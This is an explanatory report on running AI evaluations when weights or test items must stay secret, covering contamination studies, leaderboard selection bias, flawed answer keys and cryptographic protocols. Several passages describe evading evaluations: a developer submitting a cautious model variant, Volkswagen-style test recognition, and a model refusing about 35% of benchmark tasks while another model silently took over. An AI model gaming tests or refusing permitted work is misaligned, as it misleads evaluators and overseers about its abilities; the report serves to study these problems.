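# Evaluating AI models when the model, the data or the test must stay secret

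## What each side keeps secret, and five ways to arrange the test

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test that someone other than the model's developer designs and scores. Governments and researchers run such tests to learn what a model can do and whether it is dangerous, and developers cite the results to argue that a release is safe. Many of these evaluations run into a conflict over confidentiality, because developers of commercial models keep the model secret and evaluators often keep the test secret, but scoring the model requires bringing both together on some computer.

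Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 chemistry questions and kept them unpublished, as a private test set. The questions, an answer key and a scoring rule together form a benchmark. A developer has a closed model, which outsiders can use but can't download. The model has an architecture, which is the plan of the computation, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied the weights would have most of the model, but would still need the architecture and some code to run it.

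*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research India, writes the test as a formula. M is the model's architecture, w is its weights, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ are the questions and l₁ to l₁₀₀₀ are the correct answers. For each question, zᵢ is 1 if the model's output M(w, xᵢ) matches lᵢ, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy is the sum of the zᵢ divided by 1,000, so a model that gets 730 questions right scores 0.73. Both sides may be willing to publish that score, but computing it requires the weights, which the developer won't share, and the questions, which the evaluator won't share.

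### Why an ordinary test gives the questions away

The usual solution is API access. The evaluator sends each question over a network, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The weights stay with the developer, and the answer key stays with the evaluator, who does the scoring. But as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, the questions arrive on the developer's machines as plain text. One complete run gives the developer all 1,000 questions. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the developer is the recipient.

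The evaluator worries that test items will end up in a model's training data, which can raise its score without raising its ability. This is called contamination. Rajore and colleagues also count partial copies and altered versions, since a model trained on an English question may be able to answer a translation of it. Contamination can happen without cheating, because logged prompts can end up in a later training set if nobody recognises them as test items. Withholding the answer key helps somewhat, but a developer who has the questions could still pay chemists to answer them.

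A contract can partly fix this. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default, it still keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to catch abuse. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, but it reserves the right to withdraw that option for particular models and customers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether developers apply such options to external evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that a developer had done so.

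ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles, shares this doubt. It requires zero-retention agreements from every company whose model it tests, but it still calls the puzzles it uses for frontier models "semi-private", because they go out to other companies' APIs and some may leak over time. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) treats this approach, "dynamic benchmarking", as the main alternative to secrecy. Evaluators keep replacing the items with ones newer than the model's training data. The evaluator in the example would have to write another 1,000 chemistry questions each time.

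Developers now have a new reason to read prompts. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI argues that some misuse only becomes visible across many interactions, as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about toxic chemistry looks a lot like such a user. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days under its policy *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September Anthropic was backing away from the rule after business customers objected. Anthropic is now phasing in a system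 that lets customers hold the retained data in cloud storage they control, but the questions still have to reach the developer's model in readable form.

### What a developer hides, and what an evaluator hides

Bucknall and colleagues describe what each side keeps secret. For the developer, the weights come first. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, and a stolen copy is a security problem as well as a commercial one. Developers also protect the architecture and training methods, because improvements in them let a competitor reach the same performance with less computing power. Training data may contain users' content, material covered by privacy law, or copyrighted work that could expose the developer to lawsuits. Developers also keep quiet about their safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, because a description would help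 people get around them. They may also want to obscure which version of the model is being tested, which could let them submit a cautious version to the evaluator and sell one that refuses fewer requests.

The first thing the evaluator keeps secret is the test items, for the reason already given. Some items are also sensitive. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may contain classified or dangerous information, and a company or hospital that builds a benchmark from its own records may have no right to share the personal data in them.

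The evaluator may also want to keep its method secret. If a developer knows that the evaluator will measure only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, and nothing else, it can tune the filter to flag nearly everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

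There is a decent case against letting evaluators keep their tests secret. After the organisation now called METR audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give most of that help by handing over more information about the model, though the evaluator would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. Secrecy also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), recommends private questions or answers to reduce contamination. It also advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to read through its items where possible and to check whether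 others have reported results on it, both of which are harder when the test set is private.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator.

- I_M and I_E are what each of them knows.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner.
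- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires for the test, and R_M is the part of I_E that the owner requires.

A privacy problem exists if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), or if the owner requires something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the two have a *mutual* privacy problem.

In the chemistry example, P_M contains the weights and the architecture, and P_E contains the 1,000 questions. The evaluator wants to run the test on its own machines so that nobody else sees the questions, which puts the weights in R_E. The developer wants to read the prompts to monitor for misuse, which puts the questions in R_M. This is the mutual case because P_M ∩ R_E contains the weights and P_E ∩ R_M contains the questions.

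The same clash can arise when an evaluator asks for something less drastic, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. With these, the evaluator can get a precise score from fewer runs. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator can also use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

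The notation is crude. It treats each item as either private or not, so it cannot express that leaking ten questions is less bad than leaking a thousand. But it does show that the overlap depends on what each side *requires*, which can change. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and has no real need for chemistry questions, as Bucknall and colleagues concede. The evaluator likewise has little use for the weights if it can get honest answers from the right model without exposing its questions. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information, so a trustworthy assurance can replace the secret in R_M or R_E, which removes the overlap. The technical methods for secret testing mostly attempt this substitution.

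Without it, the stronger party tends to get the terms it wants. External evaluations have mostly been voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to leave models well protected and tests poorly protected. They add that a badly written law requiring developers to allow evaluations could instead favor evaluators and put the model's weights at risk.

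### Five arrangements

Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five ways to run a private benchmark. The arrangements differ in who sees what and whom the parties have to trust.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model owner | All the questions | The model's answers | The developer, not to train on the questions |
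| Trust the test owner | The result | Weights and architecture | The evaluator, to run the test correctly and keep a closed model safe |
| Trust a third party | The result | The result | The host, which sees both secrets |
| Secure enclave | The result | The result | The chip maker and the machine's operator, not to collude; the software inside |
| Secure multi-party computation | The result | The result and the architecture | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, both parties to follow the protocol |

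If the evaluator trusts the model owner, the arrangement is the same as the API test. The evaluator also has to trust that the owner ran the model it said it would.

Trusting the test owner works well for open models. The owner downloads the weights, runs the test privately and announces a score, which the developer has to trust. For a closed model, the developer would first have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, know of no case in which an outside evaluator was given a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

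A third party can receive both the model and the questions and report the score. The US standards agency, NIST, does this in a programme described in its July road map (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the results. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both kinds of submission as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified. The programme is small so far. It opened with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events, and results from a single model. This arrangement needs no new technology, but both sides must trust the host with everything, and Bucknall and colleagues think developers may resist giving up that much control.

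A secure enclave, which replaces the trusted host, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the computer's operator should not be able to read it. The developer and the evaluator each encrypt their secret so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The test then runs inside the enclave, which outputs the score. Rajore and colleagues describe the enclave as closed to everyone, including the company that hosts it. Trask and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the parties still rely on the software inside the enclave, and on the chip maker and the cloud provider not to conspire against them. If someone leaves remote login switched on, the encryption protects very little. An enclave can hide the model's architecture as well as its weights, though an early pilot in 2024 let the evaluator see the architecture.

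Secure multi-party computation needs no shared machine. It is a cryptographic protocol in which the two sides' computers exchange random-looking messages and end up with the joint result, without either side learning the other's input. Rajore and colleagues note that everyone has to know the model's architecture, which makes the method poorly suited to developers who treat the architecture as a trade secret. They also note that the most efficient systems assume both parties run the protocol exactly as written. The method takes far more time and network traffic than an enclave does.

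### How deep the evaluator can look

Tests also differ in how much of the model the evaluator can examine. The standard terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, adapted them to AI. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the activity of individual neurons or next-word probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further.

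The same paper describes an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy the weights. Terminology varies between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but can't see any of the model's internals.

Deeper access to the model does not by itself protect the evaluator's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues observe that Casper and colleagues' proposals keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch the whole test. An evaluator with nearly white-box access could still reveal all 1,000 questions to the developer.

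The evidence on how well these arrangements work is very uneven. Observational studies compare scores on public and private tests, and can show that a score is inflated more easily than they can show why. Mathematical proofs establish what a protocol hides under stated assumptions. Prototypes measure how much time and money the protection takes, often on models much smaller than the ones developers guard most closely. Security researchers attack the hardware, which can prove that a protection fails but gives much weaker evidence that it holds. In medicine and face recognition, people have practical experience of sending models to data that can't leave the place where it is held. Pilots with real developers show that two organisations can complete the legal and technical work at least once. The evidence on government agreements, and on the access outside evaluators get in practice, is mostly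 documents, interviews and workshops, and much of it comes from the parties themselves.

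## Observational studies: what happens to open tests and to private ones

The main argument for keeping a test private is that open tests leak into training data. These leaks are hard to observe directly because developers of commercial models rarely publish what they trained on. Researchers have instead measured how much test material reached a developer, looked for traces of tests in finished models, and trained small models on leaked tests to see how their scores changed.

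### How tests leak

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers written between November 2022 and October 2023 and found 212 that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, or 42%, the researchers had entered their data through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there, though not on data sent through its API. The researchers behind these 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

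Most of these researchers had little choice but to use the website, because OpenAI didn't open the API until March 1, 2023. Some kept using it afterwards because it was free. The researchers also gave OpenAI instructions along with the test questions, and several included the correct answers. Balloccu and colleagues argue that such prompts make good training material, and that the extra text makes test items harder to recognise and filter out.

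The 4.7 million figure is a rough measure of exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that data, if any, the company trained on. About 94% of the samples came from datasets in which the researchers did not separate test items from training items, and less than 6% came from test or development sets. When a paper mentioned no sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its authors had used the entire dataset.

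In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 open models for signs that they had trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or MATH, a set of competition problems. A model that has trained on a text can often continue it word for word, so they cut each problem and its solution at five points and checked whether the model produced the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. Then they repeated the test on versions that ChatGPT had reworded. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% of the original snippets right and 21.52% of the reworded ones, a drop of 16.95 points, or 44% of the original score.

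A model might do worse on reworded problems simply because the rewording is clumsy. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues compared the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which developers may train on, with the test sets, which they should not. If rewording lowers a model's score much more on the training set than on the test set, the model has probably trained on the training set. About half of the models showed signs of this.

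This is a milder finding than "half of the models had seen the test". Training on a benchmark's training set isn't cheating, and OpenAI disclosed doing so for GPT-4, but comparisons are unfair when some developers do it without saying so. There is less evidence of training on the test items themselves, though one small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every snippet in 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. The method also can't distinguish the worst case, a model that trained on both sets, from a model that trained on neither, because in both cases the drop is similar on the two sets.

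### How much a leaked test raises the score

Only a controlled experiment can measure the effect of a leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on data that deliberately included the MATH test set and its solutions. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (learned numbers), and between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. The models had to write out solutions, whereas earlier experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions.

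Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies.

The models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to nearly zero. A language model normally picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the score of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

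Test scores turned out to be a poor detector of small leaks. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct solution. They fitted it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power spent on training and R is the number of copies. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. With no copies, E was 3.594. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so if the formula holds, no amount of training on clean data could have matched it. But one copy barely changed the share of problems solved. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have missed a leak that was plain in the probabilities.

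It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to commercial models. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model in the experiment trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up 0.0014%. The share seems to matter, since further training on fresh data weakened the effect of the leak. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set also made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

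The bigger limitation is that models this small can't do competition mathematics. They scored close to zero without the leak, so nearly every point they gained came from memory. A frontier model might solve most of the problems and remember the answers to a few others, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how much of its score would come from each. It does show that a leak can produce an almost perfect score in a model that can't solve the problems, which is a good reason to keep test items out of training data.

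### Picking the best of 27 scores

Hiding a test doesn't stop a developer from choosing which scores to publish. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings. Users write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. But developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately.

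Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 such variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Neither company had to publish the scores of variants it didn't release. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with both companies on the leaderboard.

Suppose a developer runs 27 variants of a model on a 500-question test, and each variant has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of a single score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 4.5 points too high, and the developer can announce 54.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%. The average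 excess would be 3.4 points with 10 variants and 5.0 points with 50.

The 4.5-point bias is probably an overestimate for close variants of one model, because they tend to get the same questions right and so their scores share much of the same random error. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 2.2 points.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same model twice. The two copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the error margins overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. Arena was right, because with margins of about 21 points on either side, assuming the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer with 27 attempts can exploit this noise, since the best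 of 27 identical models would come out about 22 points too high.

The two sides also disagreed about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the bias fades once a model is released, because people keep voting after the selection. If a rating based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, 3,000 new votes should roughly halve the error.

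Some of the advantage isn't luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model that Singh and colleagues submitted were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. One version may actually have been better, and Arena sees nothing wrong with helping developers find their best model. But a competitor that enters only one version doesn't get that help. Testing private variants also gives a developer more of the users' prompts, which it could train on.

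In its reply, Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test many variants privately. If Arena tested a model before its release, it now labels the score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking for a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

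A fixed private test has no fresh votes to correct the error. If a developer runs 27 variants on it and announces the best score, the full selection bias stays in that score, and every extra run also reveals a little about the hidden items. Outsiders can't repeat the test to check the result, so the test's owner has to count the runs. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and it publishes results within 30 days of a model's public release, whatever its sponsors want. Results for an unreleased model have no deadline until the developer releases it.

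### Who checks a hidden answer key

Outsiders can correct an answer key only if they can read it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

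One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of this element, and chemists predict that it would be a solid.

FutureHouse blamed the selection process. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 of those and all 50 flawed questions, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully.

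Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argued that other expert-level tests have similar rates of disagreement. The true error rate remains in dispute, but both sides could examine the same questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set that it had vetted.

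With a private test, that job falls to the owner. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has stayed almost entirely private since its announcement in November 2024. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI had corrected 135 and removed 12.

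An owner can find its own test's errors, but this one took 19 months to do so, and for most of that time people cited the scores as a measure of how good AI was at mathematics. The corrections raised all the models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So the old test was still useful for comparing models, but it understated their ability. In the three easier tiers, 128 of 300 problems needed correction or removal. If all of those had a wrong official answer, a mathematician who answered every problem correctly would have scored only about 57% on those tiers.

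### FrontierMath and the developer that owns the test

OpenAI was one of the few organisations outside Epoch AI that could have checked FrontierMath's answers, because it owned them. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had paid for 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems that was still being prepared. OpenAI would get the questions in that set but not the solutions.

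Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to announce the connection, and Epoch AI got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model. Epoch AI said that the contract hadn't prevented it from telling the contributors about an industry sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically. One of its staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs written permission from OpenAI, whose own models are on the leaderboard, to show the questions to anyone else, including an independent auditor.

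The held-out problems allow a partial check of whether OpenAI's models benefited from leaked solutions. If they did, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from before the June corrections, compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups. In tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 private questions and the solutions to 237 of them. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. In tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. There the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

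Epoch AI says that neither difference is statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems, this is only weak evidence against a leak. In tiers 1 to 3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so a leak that raised the score by 10 points could easily look like chance. In tier 4, the difference is in the opposite direction, which is evidence against a large leak there, though the sample is even smaller.

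GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI had kept the problem secret, but part of the answer was already public in a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about. The model appears to have found this paper and used it to skip much of the intended work.

The corrected FrontierMath has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. In September 2026, Epoch AI also started a test that doesn't depend on secrecy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. The test has no answer key to leak or get wrong, because a computer checks each proof in the language Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

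But the problems stay fresh only until someone solves them. Epoch AI keeps a list of solutions found elsewhere, partly because later models may train on those solutions. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including solutions to many of the 68 problems.

### ARC-AGI's two levels of secrecy

ARC Prize sends a semi-private set of puzzles to commercial APIs. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, this set has 120 puzzles. ARC Prize also has a fully private set, which stays with a few trusted parties and is used to determine the final ranking in its public competition.

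The competition rules protect the private set well. ARC Prize showed contestants their semi-private scores during the 2025 contest but scored entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed, so teams could not tune their entries to the final test. Teams had to publish their code before they got an official private score. The best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the contest.

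Commercial models have done far better on the semi-private set. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for that model. Comparing these scores with the contest's 24% can't measure leakage, because the contest had closed eight months earlier and its entrants had about $50 worth of computing power, whereas ARC Prize allows up to $10,000 for a run of a commercial model. A fair comparison would need Opus 5's score on the private puzzles, but ARC Prize won't send those to an outside API and Anthropic won't hand over the weights. A double-blind pilot in 2026 aimed to solve this problem.

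For now, ARC Prize watches the difference between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can train on the public ones, so a model might score higher on them. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. But the gap also narrows as models improve, because a model that scores 97.5% on the semi-private set can't score more than 2.5 points higher on the public one.

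The two sets also differ in difficulty. The public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. Before ARC Prize verifies an outside entry, it checks that the public and semi-private scores are close enough. It has had to set a different tolerance for each version: 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

### Whether a leak caused a given score

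High scores are currently hardest to explain on ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out the rules of small games by playing them. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% there in July 2026, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. As The Decoder points out, the company developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with two other models, one of them Anthropic's earlier Fable 5. That result is consistent with targeted practice for ARC-AGI-3, but also with Opus 5 simply being better at the particular skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

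Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent developers from training a model on similar questions. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such training by fine-tuning a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena. When these made up 70% of the training mix instead of none, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the real leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that a model can do much better on a test after training on similar questions.

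A model's score also depends on the test settings. After Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol could beat it with a newer API and two additional settings. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to all API users, but admitted that differences between companies create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports results from its own standard setup and from developers' setups separately.

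Safeguards can also change a score. On a different test, Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so an evaluator who read just the responses could have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

To prove that a leak raised a model's score, a researcher would need to compare the model with the same model trained without the leaked items. Schaeffer and colleagues could make that comparison because their models were tiny. For a frontier model, it would mean repeating a very expensive training run with data that only the developer has. Asking the model to recite test items is much cheaper, but its failure to recite them is only weak evidence that they didn't leak. Balloccu and colleagues note that some developers filter out responses that closely match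 the training data, and that a model can benefit from a leaked item without being able to repeat it.

A test's owner could get better evidence by randomly dividing the items into an open half and a hidden half before anyone saw them. The halves could then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a large gap in scores would be good evidence that exposure had helped, though it wouldn't show whether the developer had trained on the open items deliberately. For a model that gets about half the items right, each half would need around 800 items for a gap of five points to equal two standard errors, whereas FrontierMath has 338 problems in total.

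## Theory: what cryptography and statistics can guarantee

Once a model is trained, it is hard to show that a leak raised its score. Cryptographers instead design tests that keep the questions from leaking or that expose cheating with a known probability. These guarantees are mathematical, but they hold only under assumptions about how the parties behave, and they don't cover everything an evaluator cares about.

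### Multiplying two secret numbers

A language model mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results, so running one under secure multi-party computation requires a way to multiply two numbers that no single party knows.

Suppose one weight is 7 and one input is 5. Software turns each question into numbers like this before the model processes it. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 counts as 7 and −6 counts as 94. The developer picks a random number, 62, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. Cryptographers call these two numbers shares of the weight. The evaluator sees only 45, which was equally likely for any weight. The evaluator splits the input the same way, keeping 81 and sending the developer 24.

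To add two shared numbers, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides also need two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Each side holds one share of each, so neither knows a, b or c. A third party can hand out these shares before the test, or the two sides can generate them with slower cryptography.

| Number | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum (last two digits) |
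|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Input x | 24 | 81 | 5 |
| Random a | 40 | 73 | 13 |
| Random b | 90 | 39 | 29 |
| c = ab | 15 | 62 | 77 |
| d = w − a | 22 | 72 | 94 |
| e = x − b | 34 | 42 | 76 |
| Product wx | 59 | 76 | 35 |

Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The two sides announce the results and add them up, which gives d = 94 and e = 76. Announcing these numbers is safe because a and b are random and the two sides use them only once. Since w = d + a and x = e + b, the product is

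wx = de + db + ea + c.

Both sides know d and e, so each can compute its part of the last three terms from its own shares, and the developer adds de. The developer ends up with 59 and the evaluator with 76. These add up to 135, which counts as 35, the product of 7 and 5.

Donald Beaver published this trick in 1991. In a real test, the two sides would feed their shares, 59 and 76, into the next step instead of adding them, and would combine shares only at the end to get the score. Rajore and colleagues used a faster related method called function secret sharing, which also works on randomly masked numbers. It still took about 230 times as long per question as running the same 7-billion-parameter model normally.

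The evaluator normally learns the architecture, because both computers have to carry out the same operations in the same order. From those operations, the evaluator can work out how many layers the model has and how wide they are. A developer could disguise the architecture by adding dummy layers, but each one would require extra computation.

Cheating is easy in the basic version. Suppose the model got 730 questions right, and the two sides hold shares of that number. If the developer adds 200 to its share before they combine them, the result is 930 and the evaluator can't tell. The fastest protocols assume that nobody does this. They protect against "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but study every message for clues about the other side's secret.

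Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, object that the parties to an audit don't trust each other. Stronger protocols attach a secret check value to every shared number, which a cheat would have to guess to change the number undetected, but they need more computation and communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a small eight-layer image model with protection against cheats could take 5 petabytes of communication, or $450,000 in cloud fees. Testing a model takes far less computation than training it, so an evaluation would cost much less.

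Even the stronger protocols accept whatever weights the developer enters. A developer could enter a specially cautious version of the model, and the protocol would correctly compute that version's score.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs suit a developer who runs the test alone and wants outsiders to believe the result. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which in the simplest case is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single weight changes. It then proves that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and produce a given answer to a given question.

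The proof software writes the model's computation as a grid of whole numbers that have to satisfy simple equations. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, for instance, rounding a/c to the nearest whole number b becomes

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 17/5, the right answer is 3, and the equation holds with r = 9. A developer who entered 4 would need r = −1, which is out of range.

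The software encodes the grid as polynomials, and the verifier checks them at a few random points, because checking every equation would take as long as running the model and would expose the weights. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, so if the verifier draws from a vastly larger set of points, it will almost certainly detect a false entry. Random masking keeps the checked values from revealing the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error of a recent system without masking at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

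These figures depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Some systems also need random numbers from a one-time ceremony. More than 75 parties had contributed to the ceremony available to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, and it is secure if at least one contributor was honest.

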